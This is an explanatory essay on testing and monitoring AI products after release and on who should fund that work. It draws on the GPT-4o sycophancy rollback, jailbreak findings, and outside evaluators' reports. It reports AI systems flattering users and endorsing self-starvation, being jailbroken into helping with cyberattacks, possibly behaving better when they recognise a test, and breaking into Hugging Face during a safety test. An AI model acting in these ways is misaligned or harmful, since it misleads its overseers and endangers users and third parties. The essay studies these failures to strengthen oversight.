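# Testing and monitoring AI products after release, and who should pay for it

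## What does it mean to monitor an AI product after release?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about an AI system's behaviour, use and effects after release. It includes routine work, such as counting outages and reading complaints, as well as red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find flaws its makers can fix. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI testers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security, which took it from military war games in which a "red team" played the enemy.

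Companies test AI models before launch, but the products and their users keep changing afterwards, so someone has to keep testing and monitoring the products for as long as they are in use. It is an open question who should do this and who should pay for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants asked several times who should do the monitoring.

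The developer is the company that builds and maintains the AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. OpenAI is both for its own chatbot, ChatGPT. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

### One chatbot from launch to withdrawal

ChatGPT offered a model named GPT-4o from May 2024 to February 2026, with one short break, and OpenAI has published a good deal about what it checked during that time.

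Testing of GPT‑4o began before launch and continued after it. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions from early March to late June 2024. In the last of four phases, 65 of them used the voice feature in the iPhone app, as a customer would. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice. OpenAI responded with a classifier, a second program that checks the audio as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the approved ones. The classifier runs on live conversations, so OpenAI continues to monitor for this flaw after release.

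OpenAI then made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine for each. Staff run fixed sets of test questions, try the model by hand and carry out safety checks. Then a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's (an A/B test). Monitoring continues after the full release, and OpenAI sometimes acts on it quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini, another ChatGPT model, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

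New features change what can go wrong with an AI product. On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT became able to use all of a user's past conversations, according to a post on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). OpenAI later saw cases in which memory made the chatbot's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. By October 2026 users could connect their iCloud mail and calendar and have ChatGPT change events, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*, so testers now have to check the changes it makes to a calendar as well as the text it writes.

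The way people used ChatGPT also changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, many of whom had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated from live traffic that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million users, that would be 350,000 and 750,000 people. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

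OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). At this stage the company was watching which uses people could not easily move elsewhere. But GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model, so a flaw found the following month could still have affected those companies' customers.

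### Watching and probing

Passive monitoring collects logs, user reports and incident records from ordinary use. For ChatGPT, the incident records include a group of mental health lawsuits that a court has coordinated in California. In active red-teaming, testers create evidence themselves by provoking the system. Either method can find the same flaw, as the most closely documented one in GPT-4o shows.

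In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday and spent the next two days monitoring passively, by watching usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user complaints before the reversal. OpenAI lists its signals together, so outsiders cannot tell which of them revealed the problem.

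The active route needed one conversation, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg. The user was on the public product, but a tester could have typed the same request a month earlier. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them because the users in the A/B test liked it.

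People enjoy flattery even though it is a flaw, so passive monitoring based on approval ratings will tend to count it as an improvement. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal for this update, and it believes the signal helped cause the problem.

Rare events are also hard to monitor. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and that an automated detector is right 99% of the time on dangerous and harmless conversations alike. In a million conversations, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and for this reason it also runs structured tests on deliberately difficult cases instead of relying on live traffic alone. Passive monitoring is still useful because it gives a rough estimate of how often something happens to real people, which clever prompting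 cannot provide.

### Six things to monitor

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation, so red-teaming a live product counts. It sorts the field into six categories, drawing on 87 papers and on the workshops, which had more than 250 participants in total. The examples here apply the categories to a consumer chatbot.

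| Category | Guiding question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Putting the same arithmetic questions to the chatbot every week to catch a drop after an update |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Recording response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Checking whether replies flatter users |
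| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Trying out new jailbreaks |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and rules? | Looking for use that breaks the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Studying whether heavy users, as a group, see less of other people |

Rao and colleagues do not match the categories to methods, but what a red-teamer can observe mostly determines where red-teaming is useful. It suits security best, because testers can find jailbreaks by attempting them. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Red-teaming covers functionality, human factors and compliance only in part. A tester can show that the chatbot will give a wrong answer, praise self-starvation or produce content that a rule forbids,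 but cannot show how many users receive such replies, how they take them, or whether the company keeps the records that a law requires. Meters and logs are the right tools for monitoring operations. Red-teaming cannot detect large-scale impacts, since a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any one transcript.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. If so, more red-teaming would only partly fill the gap.

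### Who tests, and what they can see

People in the field sort testers by how independent they are of the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers are outsiders the developer engages, and third-party testers are outsiders who act independently of it. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, gives the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers as second-party examples in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. Third-party testers can include any user, journalist or security researcher.

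The further testers are from the developer, the less access they have. Staff can see logs, training methods and unreleased versions. Second parties see only what the developer agrees to show them, which varies a lot. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises and found that recruited crowds got API access and a time limit, whereas hand-picked experts had looser limits and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. These differences affected the results, as crowds under time pressure kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce and left harder areas untested. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company with access to its systems and staff, get more access than most second parties.

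Third parties usually have access only to the public product. But together they outnumber any company's staff and cover more languages and professions. They also have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly when something new appears. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, lists these advantages too. Some third parties earn money through bug bounties, which are cash rewards for reporting flaws that fall within published rules. The GPT-4o episode shows what an outsider can and cannot find. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the faulty version into revealing its hidden system prompt, and he compared it with the prompt after the reversal to find changes that might explain the flattery, as Fortune (2025) reported. He could not see the new training signal, which the public learned about only when OpenAI chose to describe it.

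A developer cannot see everything its model does once other companies deploy it. It may not know what the model is doing in the bank's assistant unless the bank monitors use and passes the information on, which the bank may have promised its customers not to do. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) extends the chain to cloud hosts, which can know which companies run which models, and to application providers, which can know how people use the product. It also includes people affected by a model they never use, such as a job applicant whose CV it rejected. They may hold the best evidence of harm without knowing that a model was involved. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central party to monitor them.

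### What red-teaming can prove

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with an audit, which checks an organisation or a system against a stated standard. OpenAI had such a standard in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune that it has an entire section against sycophancy. In April 2025, an auditor could have asked which release check enforced that section and found that none did, without typing a prompt. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work in computer security arguing that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being graded disclose less about their weaknesses.

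A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers consistently, so that versions can be compared. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated scoring rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 92% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 27% for the previous version. Red-teamers have no fixed questions and change approach after each failure. Each method can inform the other, and OpenAI built its new mental health test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Scores on such sets do not describe ordinary use, where OpenAI estimated that poor responses to difficult mental health conversations fell by 65%. The scores and this estimate also depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians who graded responses for it agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

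Red-teaming can prove that a flaw exists, as the hunger conversation did, but CSET notes that it cannot prove that there are none. If testers try 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 (the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^3000 falls to 0.05). With 500 million users each having one conversation a week, that still allows up to 500,000 failures a week. Red-team testers also focus on areas where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random, so finding no failures is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can put a number on how much.

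A clean result can also go out of date. CSET describes a red-teaming exercise as a record of the model at one moment, whose findings may no longer hold after a change to the model, its safeguards or the team of testers. Continuous red-teaming addresses this by repeating the exercise for as long as the product is available, but it doesn't change the statistical limit.

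## Why is testing before release not enough?

Before a launch, a limited number of testers try a limited number of prompts by a deadline the company sets, on a version of the product that may change the following month. The flaws they miss reach the public. This is a good reason to keep testing throughout a product's life, but the argument is weaker for irreversible harms, because later tests find them too late.

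### Rare failures

A chatbot accepts any text, and often files, images and instructions to operate other software, so testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose that a model fails dangerously on one prompt in a million, and that testers send it 100,000 prompts, each of which succeeds or fails independently of the others. The probability that they see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

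so they would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. After launch, suppose the public sends a billion prompts a week. At the same failure rate, that produces about 1,000 failures a week, or one every ten minutes. Users get through as many prompts as the testers sent in about a minute.

Testers can catch rarer failures by sending more prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, they would need to send about three million. A program can do that, but someone then has to spot what may be a single bad reply among three million.

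Adversarial testers do better than random sampling when they focus on the right topic. Suppose that half of all failures come from one topic, which makes up only one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, and that the model fails about once in 200 prompts on that topic. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts on it has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the tester sends them on other topics instead, the chance is about 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 random prompts.

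Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep rewording the request until a version works, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use may be easy for that person to reach. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. (Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.) They also report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, to help with cyberattacks.

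The assumption of independence is weak and overstates the testers' chances. Test prompts often come from templates, with a few words changed each time. If 100,000 prompts come from 1,000 templates, and all the prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only about 1,000 independent attempts, and their chance of finding the flaw falls from 9.5% to about 0.1%. The figure of 1,000 failures a week is an average, so it doesn't depend on independence. But real failures would probably come in bunches, because people copy a phrasing that works once someone has posted it.

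The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often under test as in use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes him as writing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe no one is watching. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, made a similar point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, adding more test prompts will not correct the estimate. Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem, because most users aren't testing the model.

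### Models and tools that change

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, released in September. OpenAI changed only what the model would refuse and who could use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3% when refusals did not count as correct.

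OpenAI made this change on purpose, and it gives Rosalind only to organisations it has approved. Still, the change means that a test result for a set of weights does not cover every product that uses them. A deployer who writes new instructions for a model, or connects it to a customer database, also changes the product, and may do so without telling the developer.

Access to tools can also change test results. On the day Rosalind came out, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's published scores on a difficult biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had run the evaluation with web search on, while the comparison models had worked without it. That one setting caused the small difference.

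The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is still the clearest case of a change that made a consumer chatbot worse. OpenAI says it took about three days to recognise the flaw and two to repair it. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its launch a year earlier, but they could not have found this flaw because the update introduced it.

Developers can guard against some of this with regression testing, which repeats old tests on a new version. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier test periods on it and added new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which programs generate the attacks. Regression tests are cheap and worth running, but they catch only flaws that someone has already found.

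### Users and languages nobody planned for

Testers probably imagine users somewhat like themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group that began in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Any developer would have expected some terrorists to try a chatbot, but it is harder to foresee an armed group teaching its recruits to jailbreak one. That training changes the risk, because developers can no longer assume that only skilled people will get past the safeguards. The reports do not show that any attack succeeded because of a model's help.

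Most unexpected use is ordinary, like the growing number of people who turned to ChatGPT for personal advice. Developers find it even harder to anticipate how people will use a product when another company serves the user. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people come across AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other deployers. A developer's testers can't know who a bank's customers are or what they will ask.

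Testing before release also leaves out many languages. GPT-4o's outside testers spoke 45 languages. Staff can machine-translate English test prompts into some of the others, but the translations will miss slang, local names for drugs or weapons, and the ways people in a particular place talk about suicide. The chatbot's first real test in a language outside the 45 may well come only at launch.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

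The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is a document of about 19 pages with a checklist that testers can fill in and publish alongside their results. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups its demands under five headings:

- **Access and resources.** Testers need enough of both to do the work. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one that customers will get, and another without safeguards.
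- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not control the tester, and the tester discloses its ties.
- **Autonomy.** Testers choose their methods and write their own conclusions.
- **Transparency.** Readers learn which tests the evaluators ran, and with what settings.
- **Sensitive information.** Testers may withhold dangerous details. SecureBio does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable.

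Adoption of the standard is voluntary, and it has critics. For example, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest, not time.

AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, then received four business days, or six calendar days, according to the disclosure that NPR reports. That is a fifth of the standard's figure. Testers wrote the standard and would naturally like more time, so 20 days is better read as a professional opinion than as a measured minimum. The standard also calls this much time "often necessary", not always required, so OpenAI broke no rule. But whatever the right number is, a tester who drops part of a plan for lack of time leaves something unexamined.

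Outside testers often have little time to examine a model before its release. SecureBio reports that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six weekdays. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, it had 15 weekdays between first access on 26 October and its final report on 13 November. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, which can further limit how many prompts they run.

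Extra days of testing before release can help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which the model has to design genetic sequences that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. With OpenAI's separate content filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, its fifth weekday of access, and received updated versions on 6 November. After it reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the task. On GPT-6 Astra's schedule, SecureBio's time would have run out before it delivered its preliminary findings. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have had some protection anyway.

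A longer window would not solve the problem of rare failures, though. If four days allow 100,000 independent prompts, 20 days allow 500,000, and the chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure rises from 9.5% to about 39%. Testers would still miss it more often than not. The AI Evaluator Forum has also asked for outside scrutiny that goes beyond the launch. In its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called on companies to let embedded evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm, as well as the systems themselves.

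### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model. Within days the US government had access to it suspended over an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak, a way of getting the model to help with hacking that did not work across many kinds of harm. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the suspension was an export control order that lasted nineteen days and shut down Anthropic's frontier (most capable) models.

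It is less clear who found the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the jailbreak "alleged" and name no discoverer, and De Mooy describes a government process with no published criteria. The suspension lasted nineteen days, but the repair may have taken more or less time. So the episode is poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. It is better evidence of the disruption to customers, who lost the product for nearly three weeks over a flaw found after launch. Anthropic later opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

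OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o was easier to fix because an update had caused it, so the company could restore the version from the week before. A company that finds a jailbreak in a brand new model has no earlier version of that model to restore, so it can either try to block the technique while the product stays up or withdraw the product.

Tests before release may also examine something other than the finished product. OpenAI switched off its biology content filters while SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so that SecureBio could measure the model's underlying capabilities. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't show how well the filters work. OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio tested the safeguards after that. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%,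 according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, so it was not refusing at random. SecureBio's summary gives no date for fixing the safeguards.

### Does later testing excuse careless launches?

Some people will object that a promise to keep testing gives companies permission to launch too early. A company that expects to patch its product later has less reason to look hard for flaws beforehand, so its customers end up finding them. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI may have found it easier to overrule its expert testers on the GPT-4o update because it knew it could reverse the update in a day or two. It also gave SecureBio four days with Astra while preparing to deploy broad monitoring of the model's behaviour.

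Neither case proves that testing after release caused companies to shorten testing before it. Competition between companies is a simpler explanation. If testing after release stopped, companies would still hurry their launches, and fewer people would be looking for the flaws. The objection does show that a company should not be able to count testing after release as a substitute for testing before it. The GPT-6.2 case supports this, since OpenAI repaired the missing refusals before any customer had the model.

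Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks the launch date matters less than either side supposes. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", he wrote on X, in a post that Axios quotes. He expects that a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests. At least one case supports his view: in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. His argument is a good reason to start testing earlier, but testing still needs to continue after release, because a chatbot that flatters people in distress harms few people until customers use it.

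The better reason not to rely on testing after release is that a repair affects only future conversations. A developer can withdraw a flattering update, and most people who saw it will have come to little harm. But the developer cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen from someone who has saved them, undo a break-in that an attacker has carried out with a model's help, get back the data that the attacker copied, or bring back someone who has died by suicide. In the worked example, about 700 failures occur during the five days a repair takes. That may be tolerable if each failure is a wrong answer about train times, but not if even one is usable help with a biological weapon.

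So testers need to look for severe and irreversible harms in particular before launch, with the real safeguards switched on as well as off. The outside test of Sol's working biology safeguards came after some customers already had the model. That seems the wrong way round, although limiting the release to trusted organisations reduced the danger.

Staged release partly addresses the flaws that remain after testing. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions at launch, and De Mooy describes a two-week gated rollout for GPT-5.6. If a company gives a model to 1% of its users first, and they behave like the rest, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 10 times a week instead of 1,000. The company also sees fewer examples of the failure, so it has to look harder during that period than it would after a full launch. Developers of open-weight models can no longer stage a release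 once they publish the weights. People who have downloaded a copy can keep using it after someone finds a flaw, and the developer can't withdraw it.

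## Why should the developer pay?

If testing has to continue for as long as a product is on offer, somebody has to keep paying for it. Louisa Bartolo and Dominique Carlon, media scholars at Queensland University of Technology, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University argue that it should be the company, in Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws*. They mention OpenAI's call for contract red-teamers, which the company made in September 2023, as recent news, so they were probably writing that autumn. Their argument has five steps:

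1. Nobody can tell from an AI system's code how it will behave, so people have to find out by experiment. The possible inputs are too many for any one in-house team.
2. Products therefore need red-teaming before release and throughout their consumer-facing lifetimes.
3. The company profits from a safer product, and users who post jailbreaks and bad replies online do part of the work for nothing.
4. People who never use the product still face some of its risks, such as defamation, bias and damage to elections, and they cannot opt out.
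5. So the company should pay for the work instead of hoping that volunteers will do it or waiting for a government to step in.

Someone must do the testing, but that doesn't settle who should pay for it. The argument for charging the company rests on its profits and on the risk to bystanders. The profit argument is about fairness. Bartolo and colleagues contrast AI companies with Wikipedia, whose volunteers support a non-profit they believe in. I think this is the weaker reason, because a restaurant that improves its cooking after reading online reviews doesn't owe the reviewers wages. The risk to bystanders is the same whether or not the developer makes money, and economists have studied that kind of problem for a century.

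### Paying testers, charging the company and publishing results

Bartolo and colleagues want testers to be paid, the company to bear the cost, and the results to be public. They present these as one proposal for "public" and "paid" red-teaming, but each could be adopted without the others.

| Example | Are testers paid? | Does the developer bear the cost? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
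| Users posting jailbreaks on social media | No | No | Yes |
| A *New York Times* columnist, Kevin Roose, testing Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Yes, by his newspaper | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, as announced in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, because testers sign an NDA |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | No | It pays for handling the reports | Yes, once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |

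Each demand also needs its own defence. Paying testers rewards their labour and may bring in people from more backgrounds and language groups than volunteering does. Publishing results puts pressure on a company that might otherwise ignore a flaw its own red team found and hope few people notice. Bartolo and colleagues accept some secrecy before release, but would forbid NDAs on testing after it. Someone who thinks publishing a jailbreak is dangerous can reject that ban and still agree that the developer should pay.

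### Costs that fall on other people

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou described businesses that cause losses they do not have to pay for, such as the damage from factory smoke. Economists call these losses external costs. Pigou proposed a tax to make businesses take them into account.

A jailbreak could get a chatbot to help a user break into a clinic's computers and copy patients' records. The clinic and its patients may not be the developer's customers, and in that case they cannot protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the losses from such break-ins, through lost customers and repairs, and that more testing reduces the losses as follows. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

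| Spending on testing | Total losses from break-ins | Developer's tenth of the losses | Developer's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 22 |

A developer that considers only its own costs will spend $2 million, though $5 million would be best for everyone. So external costs imply that companies will do too little testing, but not necessarily none. If the developer had to bear all the losses, its total cost would be the figure in the last column, and it would choose $5 million without being ordered to. Spending $10 million would cost more than it saved, so the argument doesn't justify unlimited testing.

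Pigou's reasoning supports charging the company for harm, and testing is only one way to reduce harm. A regulator could order the $5 million of testing directly, but it would need to know the table's approximate figures, which the developer is better placed to know.

Harm to users is less clearly an externality, because people choose to use a chatbot and could in principle weigh the risk, but that is hard to say of children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing doesn't establish that a chatbot caused her death. But if one contributed, she was too young to judge the danger, and her family suffered a loss that the chatbot's price didn't reflect.

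### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". This isn't always the person most to blame. In the clinic case the attacker is most to blame, but the police may never catch him and he probably couldn't pay for the damage.

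The clinic could protect itself, but this might cost more in total than testing the model. If 20,000 clinics each had to spend $1,000 on extra defences against attackers who have a chatbot's help, the total would be $20 million, four times the cost of the developer's best testing programme. But clinics need basic security anyway, because many attackers don't use a chatbot. If the attacker got in through a password that the clinic had never changed, the clinic could have prevented the attack most cheaply. The developer is responsible for the extra danger that its model adds.

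Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, who bears the cost would not affect how much prevention took place. The clinics could pool their money and pay the developer to test. In practice, 20,000 clinics cannot easily negotiate as one, and none of them knows which company's model the next attacker will use, so the amount of prevention depends on who bears the cost under law or custom.

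The developer also has better information and can usually repair the flaw. After a break-in, it can search its records for other uses of the same technique and try to block it for every customer at once. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, only OpenAI could withdraw it.

The developer's advantage in repair has limits, though. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, while a small code change often repairs ordinary software. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image-recognition programs, but they have made little progress toward robust programs. It is less clear how far this applies to jailbreaks. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks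 from a few examples.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block known attacks and make new ones harder, even without a complete fix. It cannot do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing such a model after release mostly produces warnings for deployers and lessons for the next model, so the case for making the developer pay for testing is stronger before release than after.

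### Developer or deployer?

Often a company other than the developer decides how people will use a model. For *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected public comments on who should be responsible. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on operators, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. Others stressed that developers have privileged knowledge and control early design decisions. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers share responsibility according to their roles. It wants developers to tell deployers about a model's intended uses, and deployers to report back on its actual effects.

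The same division works for funding, at least in simple cases. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on one model, and each spends $20,000 looking for the same jailbreak. Together they spend $20 million to find a flaw the developer could have found once, so it makes sense for the developer to pay for tests of the shared model. If a bank connects its assistant to customers' accounts, only the bank knows how that connection works, and it should pay to test it.

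Some flaws result from decisions by both companies. A model may tend to obey instructions hidden in an email, which does little damage until a bank lets the model move money. I would have the developer pay to test whether the model obeys hidden instructions, and the bank pay to test the model's connection to its payment system. Their contract can divide the costs differently, but it should cover both tests, because the bank's customers have no say in it.

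### Customers, small firms and taxpayers

Even if the developer pays, its owners may not bear the cost, since the company may raise its prices. How much it raises them depends on competition and on the kind of cost. A fixed testing budget gives a dominant company little reason to change its prices, because the price that was most profitable before still is. A charge for each conversation is easier to pass on. The cost per user could be small for a popular product, as a $50 million annual programme comes to 10 cents a year for each of 500 million users. Passing on the cost also fits Pigou's argument, because the people who use the chatbot then pay for its risks, instead of clinic patients who may never have opened it.

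A fixed cost hurts small companies more than large ones. A $5 million programme takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Bartolo and colleagues recognise this and want larger firms to carry more of the cost, perhaps through a progressive tax. They add that publishing the results would let small companies learn from tests that big ones had paid for. But it would also give big companies less reason to pay voluntarily, since their rivals would share the benefit.

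Another option is to exempt small firms. This is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as flattery or wrong answers. An exemption is harder to defend when a product could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful attack could be a disaster however little the company earns. Many small firms also build on a larger company's model, so their duty would cover only what they had added.

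Taxpayers benefit from safer chatbots too, so perhaps they should help pay for testing and monitoring. The usual reply is that people who live near a factory benefit when it fits a filter to its chimney, but don't owe the factory anything. This reply depends on the neighbours having a right to clean air. I think it is fair to assume that people who never agreed to use a chatbot have a similar right not to be harmed by one, but the assumption is weaker for people who use one for free.

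The case for public money is stronger when the benefit extends beyond one product. If a company invents a better way to test chatbots, its competitors can copy it, so no company has enough reason to invest in such methods. Bartolo and colleagues also accept that red-teaming cannot address mass unemployment or the erosion of the information ecosystem, and research on those problems would need another source of funds.

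The most serious objection is that a company that pays for testing may control what the testers find. It could choose agreeable testers, limit their questions or keep their reports secret. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have the company provide the money and someone else appoint the testers. Current proposals often leave both to the company. For example, a Massachusetts Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

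### Would liability be enough?

If courts made the developer in the worked example compensate every victim in full, it would choose the $5 million programme out of self-interest, and a separate duty to fund testing would be unnecessary. In practice, liability falls short of full compensation in several ways.

Victims can't sue the developer until they know its product was involved, and a clinic may discover the theft without ever learning that a chatbot helped. If only a fifth of the losses that fall on outsiders lead to successful claims, the developer's share of all losses rises from 10% to 28%. Its total cost is then $9 million if it spends $2 million on testing and $9.2 million if it spends $5 million, so the lawsuits cost it money but it still chooses to spend $2 million.

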